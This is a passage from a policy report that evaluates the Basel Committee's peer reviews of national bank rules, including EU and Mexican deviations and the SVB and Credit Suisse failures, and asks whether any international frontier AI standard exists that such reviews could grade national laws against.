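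A few corrections changed the substance of the rules. Basel II had a capital floor, a forerunner of today's output floor, which limited how far banks could lower their capital requirements by using internal models. China would have dropped this floor for each bank three years after approving its models, but the regulator agreed to keep it. Chinese rules also gave no value for the multiplier that Basel applied to modelled risk-weighted assets for credit risk, which was 1.06.

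No Chinese bank had permission to use internal models at the time, though six had applied. These corrections therefore cost the banks nothing and had no effect on their capital ratios in 2013. They did close the gap before any bank used such models, which is a benefit of reviewing rules early.

The regulator did not correct other deviations. It applied a fixed risk weight to claims on Chinese banks, which was stricter than the Basel standard at the time but would become weaker than the standard if rating agencies downgraded the Chinese government. Assessors judged this potentially material and lowered the component's grade to largely compliant. The regulator said only that it was willing to revise the rule if China's rating changed significantly. It also left gaps in the disclosure rules but still received the top grade overall.

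There is direct evidence that the review prompted Saudi Arabia's changes. In July 2015, two months before the Committee published its report, the central bank (SAMA) issued a circular, *Amendments in LCR Rules*, announcing corrections and amendments to the liquidity rules "in view of a recent review" by the RCAP team. The timing of China's changes also suggests that the review prompted them, although its regulator reviewed its capital rules every two years and might have found some of the gaps on its own.

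Authorities in Hong Kong and Mexico also amended their rules during the assessment, and their results reflected the changes, according to The Philippine Star's *Hong Kong, Mexico pass Basel III review* (2015). The Basel Committee (2016) announced that Indonesia had amended its rules that year to address differences the assessors had identified, but its capital framework was still graded only largely compliant.

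China and Saudi Arabia could act quickly because their regulators had the power to issue the missing text themselves, and hardly anyone else had a reason to defend the gaps. The high number of rectifications therefore shows mainly that peer review is good at fixing omissions and drafting errors. A review of frontier AI rules would probably succeed most easily with the same kinds of problems, for example where an agency had forgotten to set a deadline for reporting incidents and could add one itself.

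### What happened after publication

Some deviations remain after the cut-off date. A Risk.net article, *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, reported 98, of which 32 were material. It said the authorities had addressed most of them, but some members were "dragging their feet".

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each assessed jurisdiction prepared its own follow-up report on action taken or planned by the end of 2018 (Basel Committee, 2019). The Basel Committee's (2026) list of assessments shows no such self-reports after March 2019. Since then, a government that left a deviation in place has faced little formal pressure until its next assessment, which may be many years away.

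The European Union is the best test of whether a poor published grade changes national rules, since it is the only jurisdiction that failed overall in the capital round. Its legislators have rewritten the bank capital rules twice since 2014, so they have had two chances to remove the deviations from the Basel standards.

The supporting factor for loans to small and medium-sized firms had contributed to a materially non-compliant component grade. Originally it multiplied the capital requirement by 0.7619 if the borrower owed the bank no more than €1.5 million. In May 2019, two months after the last self-reports, the EU raised that limit to €2.5 million and added a factor of 0.85 for anything above it. Take a firm that owes €4 million, with a risk weight of 100% and a capital requirement of 8%:

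| | Capital the bank needs |
|---|---|
| Basel calculation, or the original EU rule | €320,000 |
| EU rule after the 2019 change | €254,380 |

Under the original rule, this firm was too large a borrower to qualify for any discount. After the change, the bank needed about 20% less capital for the same loan. The EU's next capital law, adopted in 2024, keeps the supporting factor. Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III* lists the factor among several material deviations that generally lower capital requirements.

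The credit valuation adjustment (CVA) exemption for derivatives with non-financial companies, for which the EU received its one non-compliant grade, is also still in place. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA issues follow-up peer review report* (2025) reports that the European Banking Authority was still checking in November 2025 how national supervisors dealt with the exemption for companies based outside the EU. The authority found that supervisors were largely assessing the exempted risk well enough. Their assessments make the exemption less dangerous than the written rule suggests, but the rule is no closer to the Basel standard.

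In 2014, Nicolas Véron of Bruegel expected later laws to gradually remove at least some of the EU's worst deviations. The assessors listed 11 issues for the EU to work on, and it may well have dealt with some of the less prominent ones. But his forecast has so far been wrong about the two deviations that were the main reasons for the poor grade.

### The two follow-up assessments

The Committee has formally reassessed only two jurisdictions, and neither received a higher grade. Japan was already rated compliant overall in 2012, the highest grade, so it could not move up. It kept that grade in 2016, by which time it had filled some of the gaps from the first assessment with new rules on capital buffers and on how capital instruments absorb losses.

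In December 2023 the Basel Committee lowered its grade for Mexico's liquidity rules from compliant, the grade they had received in 2015, to largely compliant. The component on liquid assets dropped two grades, to materially non-compliant. Mexico had not weakened the rule since 2015; it had always let banks count the government's foreign-currency bonds as top-quality liquid assets without limit, whereas Basel sets a limit. In 2015 assessors had judged this deviation unlikely to become material.

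By 2022 the deviation was material. It raised the liquidity coverage ratios of six large banks by an average of 10.3 percentage points, and by 51.9 points at one unusual bank. Without that bank, the average effect was 2.7 points and the largest was 10.7. All six banks would also have met the 100% minimum under the Basel definition, so the assessors thought the risk to financial stability was probably limited.

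The Mexican authorities replied that the rule was sound and that they did not want to discriminate between government bonds in pesos and those in other currencies. They had no plans to change it and were evidently willing to accept a lower grade. The assessors described the deviation as likely to be permanent.

When many members share a deviation, the Committee can also change the standard. The Basel Committee (2025) agreed to review parts of the net stable funding ratio, focusing on areas where assessments had found common deviations. This may be sensible, since a requirement that many competent regulators have departed from could be badly designed. But if the Committee relaxes the standard, those members' grades could improve without any change in their rules, and a reader who saw only the grades might think the rules had improved.

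### The final Basel III package

Deterrence is the hardest effect to observe, because there is no record of the weak rules that governments decided not to write. The final Basel III package is at least a partial test of deterrence, because by the time governments turned the package into law, every member had been through the capital round and knew how the assessors worked.

The original deadline was January 2022, which the Committee's oversight body moved to January 2023 because of the pandemic. On 30 September 2026, three quarters of member jurisdictions had published all the rules due on that date. Fewer were applying them:

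| Part of the package | Share of jurisdictions where it was in force |
|---|---|
| Credit risk | About 85% |
| Operational risk | About 85% |
| Output floor | About 85% |
| Credit valuation adjustment | Nearly 70% |
| Market risk | More than 40% |
| Everything | 47% |

Progress over the previous year was slow. Three jurisdictions published additional parts of the package, and the market risk standard took effect in only one more jurisdiction. The 47% figure matches nine of 19 jurisdictions, if the Committee counts the EU once and leaves out Russia. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that had not finished. In 2014 these three were home to 22 of the world's 30 most systemically important banks, so the count of jurisdictions overstates progress.

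The most serious departure from the package came from the United States. American agencies proposed a version in July 2023 that included the output floor, and large banks campaigned hard against it. The agencies' 2026 proposal drops the floor. It also sets no compliance date, and Bautzer and Wilkes reported in May that banks' risk teams would struggle to get money for the work without one. RCAP assessors don't count drafts, but the agencies still proposed omitting a central part of the standard, knowing that foreign supervisors would grade the final rule.

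The effect of the missing floor depends on the rest of the US rule. The 2023 proposal would have stopped banks from using their own models for credit risk. If a final rule did the same, a floor would have much less to limit. The EU allows such models widely, so dropping the floor there would probably reduce capital requirements by more.

### How delay spread

Britain and the EU had begun to postpone their own rules before the new US proposal appeared. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank supervisor, delayed its rules by a year, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. The European Commission postponed the market risk rules twice, in the end to January 2027, because it feared European banks would be at a disadvantage to American ones. The rest of the EU's package had applied since January 2025.

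European legislators were thinking this way well before the first RCAP report. A draft European Parliament report on the EU's first Basel III law criticized the United States for "reluctant implementation". It proposed that the Commission determine by March 2012 which provisions the EU could implement only if the United States did so at the same time.

The output floor could be next. The European Parliament (2024) wrote in the preamble to the 2024 capital law that the Commission would examine how the EU implements the floor, including whether to apply it to a whole banking group or to its individual parts. Wilkes (2026) writes in *Europe's next chore* that the American rejection of the floor leaves the EU with difficult decisions.

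Peer pressure can work against the standard when some members implement it late. A European minister has to weigh a possible poor grade in 2029 against complaints from banks that are losing business to American rivals now. The Committee warned in its 2020 report that late implementation puts unnecessary pressure on members that have kept to the timetable. Frontier AI developers compete across borders at least as directly as large banks do, so governments would probably face the same complaints.

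Some of the roughly 85% of jurisdictions that have the output floor in force might have left it out if they had not expected a review. But the prospect of a poor grade has been a weak deterrent at best for the biggest jurisdictions. The EU kept two deviations that had already earned it poor grades, and the United States proposed a large new one.

### Investors, reputation and domestic politics

Scholars have long disagreed about why governments follow financial standards that no court can enforce. Daniel Ho's *Compliance and International Soft Law* (2002) examined the question with data on the first Basel accord, the 1988 agreement on bank capital. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the accord, although only a small group had negotiated it. Most adopters had made no promise to their peers, so a wish to keep promises can't be the whole explanation.

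Investors who believe that a country's rules are weak may demand a higher return for lending to its banks, which gives the government a reason to fix the rules. The best evidence for this comes from outside banking supervision. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets rules against money laundering, publishes a list of countries that fall short of its standards. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries passed laws against terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted countries. Morse attributes much of this to banks and investors, who treat listed countries as riskier.

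A bank that deals with a country on that list may have to carry out extra checks, so the listing raises costs even if nobody at the bank has an opinion about the country's laws. A Basel Committee grade does not require investors to do anything.

It is also doubtful that many investors read the reports. In 2014 the press widely mistook the EU's own capital ratio for the Basel one, weeks before the Committee explained the difference at length. An investor who relied on the grades could have been misled. In 2022 Mexico's liquidity rules still had the top grade, while one large bank's ratio was more than 50 points higher than it would have been under the standard.

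Reputation among regulators probably matters more. Officials from the assessed country meet their assessors at the Committee several times a year, and they would rather not have to explain a gap that they could have closed with a circular. This fits the large number of corrections made before the cut-off date. It also explains why the effect is weaker when legislators, who don't attend those meetings, make the decision. After the 2014 assessment, the European Commission welcomed the programme, while the leaders of the Parliament's main groups attacked the Committee's legitimacy.

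Andrew Walter gives a more sceptical account in *Governing Finance* (2008), a study of East Asian countries after the financial crisis of 1997–98. Walter found "mock compliance", in which governments adopted international standards on paper while banks, companies and officials behaved much as before. Governments are most tempted to do this when real compliance would burden powerful domestic groups and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. A grade for written rules would reward such a government. Some of the rectifications in the RCAP reports may be mock compliance, but the Chinese list can't show whether they are because it covers only the text of the rules.

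The EU and the United States have both deviated openly from the Basel standards, so mock compliance does not describe them very well. Their behaviour fits the view that domestic politics determines whether countries comply. The supporting factor benefits small firms in every European constituency, and the CVA exemption makes it cheaper for manufacturers to insure themselves against changes in interest rates. Both measures somewhat increase the risk of bank failure at some unknown date. A legislator who votes for them gains supporters immediately, and few voters will ever hear about the grade.

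Das and Byres, who both worked on the RCAP, concede that some jurisdictions resisted parts of Basel III because of national interests as the memory of the 2008 crisis faded, and that banks objected to the burden. Their admission carries some weight because they have reason to present the programme favourably. They still consider the programme a success and would like it to monitor the rollback of existing rules as well.

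The domestic explanation also has limits. It accounts well for what happened to a few expensive provisions, but not for the hundreds of small corrections that regulators made without political pressure at home. Professional embarrassment, or just having a mistake pointed out, explains those more easily.

### Good grades and good intentions

A government that already meant to follow the standard will get a good grade whether or not the review influenced it. In the capital round, 15 of the 19 jurisdictions were compliant overall, three were largely compliant and the EU was materially non-compliant. If all 15 would have written the same rules without any review, the programme achieved nothing in those jurisdictions, but the published grades would be the same.

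The order of the assessments adds to the problem, because a count taken halfway through a round can look better than the final result. By November 2020 the Committee had assessed ten jurisdictions on the net stable funding ratio and large exposures, and all ten were compliant with both standards. Korea and the United Kingdom, which were assessed later, each received at least one lower grade. Jurisdictions that take a standard seriously probably tend to finish their rules early and so are assessed early.

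The timing of rule changes could help answer this question. The capital reviews took place at different times between 2012 and 2016. If the reviews caused improvements, each country should have improved its rules mainly in the months before its own cut-off date. If governments were working towards full compliance anyway, the changes should be spread more evenly. China's four notices, all issued on the cut-off date, fit the first pattern.

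Even this comparison would be imperfect. The Committee does not choose the order of its reviews at random, and countries still waiting for theirs can read earlier reports and correct the same mistakes in advance. The programme would have caused those corrections, but they would look like improvements the countries had made on their own.

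## What a grade for written rules leaves out

A Basel standard can fail to protect depositors at four points. The liquidity coverage ratio, for example, tests whether a bank has enough easily sold assets to get through a month of heavy withdrawals. The standard may assume that depositors withdraw their money more slowly than they do. The domestic rule may exempt a bank that should be covered. A supervisor may notice a problem but act too late. Or the bank's managers may take foolish risks that no rule forbids. A law on frontier AI could go wrong at the same points.

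An RCAP grade covers only a country's written rules, so a bank can collapse in a country with the top grade even if the assessors made no mistake.

### Different risk weights for the same borrowers

The Basel Committee tried to cover part of this gap with separate studies of outcomes at banks. In one, *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), 32 major international banks estimated the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. Since the borrowers were the same, differences in the estimates came from the practices of the banks and their supervisors, not from riskier lending.

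The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, but disagreed about how likely each borrower was to default and how much the bank would then lose. For some outliers, these differences were enough to move a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction.

For a bank with capital of 100, a ratio of 12% means risk-weighted assets of about 833, and a ratio of 8% means 1,250. The most cautious outlier could therefore report 50% more risk-weighted assets than the most optimistic one for the same loans. Most banks fell within a narrower range.

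Estimates varied most for governments and least for companies. Governments rarely default, so banks have few past losses to use in estimating future ones.

The Committee also examined supervisory data from more than 100 major banks. Most of the variation in the banks' average risk weights reflected differences in their assets, but a material part came from differences in practice, which a comparison of written rules would not have shown.

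The results for traded assets were similar. The Basel Committee gave hypothetical portfolios to 15 banks for a first study in January 2013. It used more complex portfolios for its *Second report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets* (2013), and the banks' answers generally varied more as the portfolios became more complicated. Modelling choices were the biggest cause of the variation. The Committee recommended giving banks fewer choices and making supervisors' approval of models more uniform.

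Hypothetical portfolios can show that banks' estimates differ, but not which estimates are right. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) compared 35 banks' estimates for loans to households and small firms with actual outcomes. On average, predicted default rates were reasonably close to actual rates, but predicted losses were less accurate. The gaps were much larger at individual banks, partly because local conditions differed.

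The 2016 study also looked at how 37 banks estimated the amount a borrower would owe at default. This estimate matters for credit lines because customers often draw on them before defaulting. Some estimates had no empirical support, and some banks used data on one type of loan to justify estimates for an unrelated type.

### Outcome studies on hold

In 2013 the Basel Committee intended to assess outcomes regularly, but its 2025 handbook provides for such studies only "on an as-needed basis". The Committee now says that members must fully implement the revised rules on risk-weighted assets before it can assess their consistency again. This is sensible for a fair comparison, but fewer than half of the members have done so.

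The European Union runs its own exercise every year because its banking law requires one. The EU's banking authority reported on the 2025 exercise that banks' estimates of default probability had converged for some types of loan between 2015 and 2024 (EBA, 2026). Their estimates of losses after a default converged only slightly or showed no clear trend. A parallel exercise on traded assets covered 43 banks in 13 countries, and supervisors considered most of the deviations justified (EBA, 2026).

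The EU, the only jurisdiction to fail the Basel comparison of capital rules, regularly checks what its banks do with those rules. That doesn't excuse its deviations, but the grade alone gives a poor idea of how closely European authorities watch their banks' models.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. It had been exempt from both Basel liquidity ratios.

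The exemption dated from 2019, when the Federal Reserve rewrote its requirements after Congress passed a law loosening the rules for mid-sized banks. Under the earlier American rules, a bank had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio if it had at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB passed the foreign threshold in 2020, but under the new rules a bank of its size was exempt from the ratio unless it relied heavily on short-term wholesale funding, meaning money from sources such as other financial firms. SVB passed the threshold for wholesale funding in December 2022, but it would not have had to comply until the last quarter of 2023, and then only with a reduced version of the ratio.

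After the failure, the Federal Reserve estimated what both versions would have shown:

| End of month | Full ratio | Reduced ratio |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 73.2% | 102.5% |
| December 2022 | 90.8% | 103.1% |
| February 2023 | 82.6% | 102.5% |

The minimum is 100%, so SVB would have failed the full test and passed the reduced one. These figures assume the bank would have behaved the same way under stricter rules, which it might not have. The old rules would also have required it to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter. They would have required it to count unrealised losses on some of its bonds too, which would have cut its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%.

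The full ratio might not have saved the bank, however. SVB was about $14 billion short of it in February 2023, which implies a requirement of roughly $80 billion in liquid assets. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* also suggests that the Basel liquidity ratios may not have been suited to catching SVB's problems. The standard would probably have provided some extra time, and perhaps an earlier warning, without stopping a run of that size.

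The Basel Committee graded the American liquidity coverage rules compliant in July 2017, before the threshold change that created the exemption. It assessed the rules for banks that were internationally active and important to domestic financial stability, and did not assess individual banks' liquidity. In its 2013 procedures, the Committee had promised to update an assessment within a reasonable time if a substantial rule change could materially affect it. Its list of reports shows no second assessment of those rules, so the 2017 grade was still the latest when SVB failed.

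Assessors conducting a new assessment in 2020 would easily have found the higher threshold, but they might have had trouble calling it a deviation. The Basel Committee's *The 2023 banking turmoil and liquidity risk* (2024) confirms that the Basel framework applies to internationally active banks without defining them. The American agencies had themselves used the $10 billion foreign exposure test to identify such banks in 2014. Assessors could have argued that a bank that met this test and had a British subsidiary was internationally active. The agencies could have answered that the definition was theirs to change, and nothing in the Basel text contradicted that.

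Four months after SVB failed, the Basel Committee (2023) published its next reports on the United States, which graded the rules on stable funding and large exposures as largely compliant. SVB had also been exempt from the stable funding ratio, although the Federal Reserve estimates that it would have met the requirement.

Much of what went wrong was unrelated to the text of the Basel rules. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* lists failures by the bank's managers and directors first. They removed protection against rising interest rates and changed the assumptions behind their risk measures when the results looked bad. The bank also failed its internal liquidity tests.

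The Federal Reserve then criticises its own supervisors. They rated SVB's liquidity "strong" from 2017 to 2021. In three successive examinations they identified weaknesses in how the bank handled interest rate risk, but they didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating, but it failed before they had finished.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse is a better test of the programme because, unlike SVB, it was subject to the Basel liquidity standards. When the authorities arranged its takeover by UBS in March 2023, Swiss capital rules had held the top grade since 2013. The Committee published its report on the Swiss stable funding rules in December 2023, too late to be of much use for Credit Suisse.

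A timely report would have helped little, because the bank's stable funding ratio rose from 126% to 136% in the year to September 2022 and was never reported below the 100% minimum. Yet depositors withdrew large sums in October 2022 and again in March 2023. According to the Basel Committee, customers withdrew a quarter of the bank's deposits within seven days, faster than the rate assumed in either liquidity standard for its retail clients.

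Credit Suisse also needed a large part of its liquid assets for daily operations and same-day payments, which the liquidity coverage ratio does not cover. The bank was reluctant to use its buffer because it thought it would have to disclose a breach. Switzerland could have copied the standard into its rules word for word and still had these problems.

The Committee traces the crisis to poor risk management and repeated incidents at the bank, including breaches of legal and supervisory obligations. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, similarly blamed the bank's managers in December 2023 and asked for stronger powers, including the power to fine banks. A year later, a parliamentary commission also held the managers responsible, but it criticised FINMA for granting the bank relief from capital requirements in 2017. RCAP assessors compare general rules, so they could easily miss a concession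 to one bank.

Supervisors in both countries had seen problems before the banks failed. FSI's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026), a summary from the training institute of the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that the supervisors did not act quickly or forcefully enough. It recommends early intervention even where a bank meets all its regulatory requirements. A grade for written rules cannot show whether a supervisor is willing to intervene that early.

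### Reviews that look beyond the text

Other international bodies do assess how well authorities apply their rules. They include the IMF and the World Bank, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that audits how governments oversee aviation safety.

| Review | What it examines | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| IMF and World Bank | Laws, powers and supervisory practice, against 29 Basel principles | Compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant, non-compliant |
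| FATF, legal compliance | Laws and institutions, against 40 recommendations | Compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant |
| FATF, effectiveness | Results in practice, for 11 intended outcomes | High, substantial, moderate, low |
| ICAO | Aviation law, the regulator's resources and its actual oversight | Percentage of audit questions answered satisfactorily |

The IMF and the World Bank grade countries in almost the same terms as the Basel Committee, but they assess how well banks are supervised rather than the written rules. A country can have faultless capital rules and too few inspectors to enforce them. In 2019, for example, the IMF advised Switzerland to let FINMA hire and pay the auditors who inspect banks on its behalf, because the banks were choosing and paying them. That weakness directly affected the supervision of Credit Suisse, although nobody can say that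 fixing it would have saved the bank.

The FATF rates countries' laws and their effectiveness in practice separately, and the two ratings can differ widely. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations in place, up from 36% ten years earlier, while many still had serious trouble getting results. A single combined grade would have hidden this difference. A country can also be put on the FATF's public "grey list" for poor effectiveness, even if its laws are sound. Passing laws, as Julia Morse found listed countries did, is therefore only part of what the FATF now asks of them.

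An ICAO audit of Thailand led to one of the clearest changes in practice. In 2015 ICAO published a "significant safety concern" because Thailand's regulator had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its international airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. Even this audit covered only the government's oversight, and ICAO did not inspect the airlines itself.

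### The case for a narrow test

A test limited to written rules is easier for outsiders to check than a judgement about supervision, which depends on confidential files and interviews. Officials may also be more willing to let foreign colleagues read their regulations than examine how they handled a particular bank. And since the IMF and the World Bank already assess supervision, the Basel Committee would duplicate some of their work if it did so too.

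The argument about objectivity is only partly convincing. Finding a deviation is fairly objective, but grading it takes judgement, as the change in Mexico's liquidity grade showed. Many questions about supervision are at least as factual, such as how many inspections took place, or how many months passed between when a supervisor discovered a problem and when it formally ordered a fix.

A more serious concern is whether members would accept a wider review. Governments accept wider reviews from ICAO and FATF, but those bodies have more leverage. A treaty binds ICAO's members, and a country with a bad audit can lose air routes, while a FATF listing deters banks. The Basel Committee has no comparable leverage, and it relies on members to provide data and lend experts. Still, the Financial Stability Board's graded review of backstop funding went beyond written rules, which is some evidence that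 the Committee could ask for more.

It seems reasonable for the Committee to keep its grades for written rules, provided that someone checks what they leave out and nobody mistakes them for a judgement on a country's banks. Combining rules and supervision in one grade would make it harder to see what had gone wrong, a problem the FATF avoids by publishing two sets of ratings. The lack of outcome studies is the more urgent gap, because the studies can't resume until the slowest members have put the revised rules into force.

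## Whether there is an agreed frontier AI standard to grade against

In early December 2026, governments had no frontier AI standard that assessors could grade national laws against. The closest candidate was the G7's voluntary code of conduct for companies and other organisations. The United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and spoke of joint guardrails, but they had published no rules for either country to put into law.

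### What a text needs before anyone can grade against it

Basel assessors can grade transposition because a Basel standard meets four conditions:

1. The governments concerned, or their regulators, have agreed to it. Otherwise a poor grade shows only that a country declined to follow somebody else's rules.
2. It contains requirements for governments to put into law. A legislature can't transpose a promise that a company has made about its own conduct.
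3. It is precise enough to compare with a national law line by line. The Basel output floor is 72.5%, so a national floor of 65% is a deviation. If the standard called for an "adequate" floor, assessors would have to choose the number themselves.
4. It has a date for adoption. Without a date, a country that has done nothing is never late.

A text can meet these conditions without being legally binding, as Basel standards do. It can also be short, and governments could start with a single duty.

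None of the main candidates meets all four:

| Text | Who agreed to it | Who has to act | Precise enough? | Date for national rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | G7 governments | Organisations that develop advanced AI | Mostly not | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies | The same companies | In part | None |
| New Delhi commitments (2026) | Companies | The same companies | Doubtful | None |
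| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Standards bodies | Organisations that choose to use it | Largely | None |
| US and Chinese statements (2026) | Both governments | Both governments | No | None |

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 voluntary actions for developers, such as testing a system before release, protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and sharing information about incidents. Its list of risks to consider is fairly specific, and includes help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

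The duties are much vaguer. The phrase "where appropriate" occurs seven times, and developers need only "work towards" reporting incidents, with no deadline. The G7 also accepted that jurisdictions may take "their own unique approaches" to the 11 actions. One country could require developers to report serious incidents within three days, while another invited them to share lessons once a year. Both could say they were implementing the code, and an assessor would have no basis for finding that either had deviated from it.

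This is less of a failing than it sounds, because the G7 asked organisations to follow the code while governments worked on more lasting and detailed rules. It didn't write the code to be turned into national law.

The provision on public reporting comes closest to something assessors could use. Developers should publish a report on every significant new release, and the G7 suggests four kinds of content, including the results of safety evaluations and the system's main limitations. Governments could turn this into a gradable standard with a few changes, such as these invented ones:

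| Hiroshima code | Gradable version |
|---|---|
| Developers should publish reports | Every government must require developers by law to publish them |
| Reports cover "new significant releases" | Reports cover every new model above an agreed capability threshold |
| The four kinds of content are examples | All four are compulsory |
| Developers should keep reports up to date | Developers must publish before release and correct errors within 30 days |
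| No date | National laws must be in force by 1 January 2028 |

The threshold would be the hardest part technically, because it would need regular revision as models improve. The other changes are easy to draft. Governments would have to accept less flexibility than the original code gave them.

### The OECD's monitoring of the code

Some monitoring of the code already exists. The G7 asked the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to find ways to monitor how organisations apply it, according to a summary published by the UK government (2024). The OECD opened a public reporting scheme in February 2025 and received 25 reports in the first round (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*).

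The OECD (2026) launched a second version of its reporting framework in May, with different questions for developers and for organisations that only use AI. More than 50 organisations promised to report. They include OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Including such varied organisations may help spread good practice, but many of them have little to do with frontier AI.

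The OECD's staff check that an organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* warns that a listing on its website is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. The OECD can remove an organisation that acts inconsistently with its report, but somebody else would usually have to notice the inconsistency.

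A Basel assessment also begins with a self-assessment, but peers then test it against the rules, a step the OECD's process lacks. That process also covers only organisations, so even 50 accurate reports would not show whether Canada or Japan had put any part of the code into law.

### Promises by companies

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, China's Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

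Under the Seoul commitments, the companies were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Anyone can check whether a company has done so, but judging the framework's quality is much harder because each company writes its own.

Governments promised far less at the same summit. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their dedication to cooperation and dialogue on AI. According to the UK government, countries also aimed to develop proposals on severe risks in time for the French summit, which is still far short of setting a rule.

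China is not among the governments listed in the declaration, although Zhipu, a Chinese company, signed the company commitments. If Zhipu broke its commitments, the Chinese government would not have broken any promise of its own. The same is true of the US government and American companies, because the declaration didn't require governments to make the company commitments compulsory.

Leading frontier AI companies made further promises in New Delhi in February 2026, endorsing two core voluntary commitments announced by the Indian government (Fortune, 2026).

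### Technical standards and joint testing

International technical standards are much closer to the Basel style of drafting. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, has numbered requirements for how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and an auditor can certify that an organisation meets them.

But it covers management procedures, and it applies to a small firm that uses a chatbot as well as to a frontier developer. A developer could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. No government has to adopt it, and the members of the two organisations are standards bodies, which often can't commit their governments to anything. Governments could agree to make frontier developers follow a technical standard. Assessors would then grade governments on that agreement, using the technical standard for the detail.

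The international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, could help with measurement. Its founding members in 2024 included the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Japan, but not China. The institutes have tested the same models together to find out why their results differ, much as the Basel Committee gave banks identical portfolios.

A future standard that required testing would need the institutes' work, because a national testing duty would achieve little if two competent laboratories reached opposite conclusions about the same model. But so far the institutes have produced only methods and findings, and their governments have not promised one another that they will require developers to take the tests.

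### What the United States and China have said

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, had made joint statements about AI before 2026. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan 2026) notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident.

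The United States and China each published their own version of what their leaders agreed. According to the White House, the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" in the same places. The difference is probably harmless here, since both sides seem to mean the same technology, but in a standard it could allow a country to claim that a duty concerning "super intelligence" did not cover the models its companies were selling.

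Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define it.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave one example of what the leaders had agreed. In an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These rules differ, because software that reorders spare parts for an air base without human approval would break the first but not the second. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week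 later neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

Unlike the companies' promises, these statements commit governments, but only to talk, to open a channel and to restrain their own armed forces. None requires a government to pass a law about companies that develop frontier models, so there is nothing to transpose into national law.

The two sides also differ on where any common rules should come from. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A ministry spokesperson said in September that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Michael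 Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

Kratsios's position would rule out a global regulator, but perhaps not a Basel-style text that national authorities would agree by consensus and each country would enact for itself. Even then, rivals might not let one another review the resulting rules. The two leaders' next opportunity to say more is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

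### Proposals that borrow from financial regulation

Some proposals for frontier AI borrow directly from financial regulation, but they mostly take its rules for firms and leave out its reviews of governments.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, applies ideas from Basel III to the models that AI companies use internally. It argues that AI governance has two gaps that bank regulation also had before 2008. Discovering a risk doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, and reviewing models one at a time can miss a danger building up across several companies.

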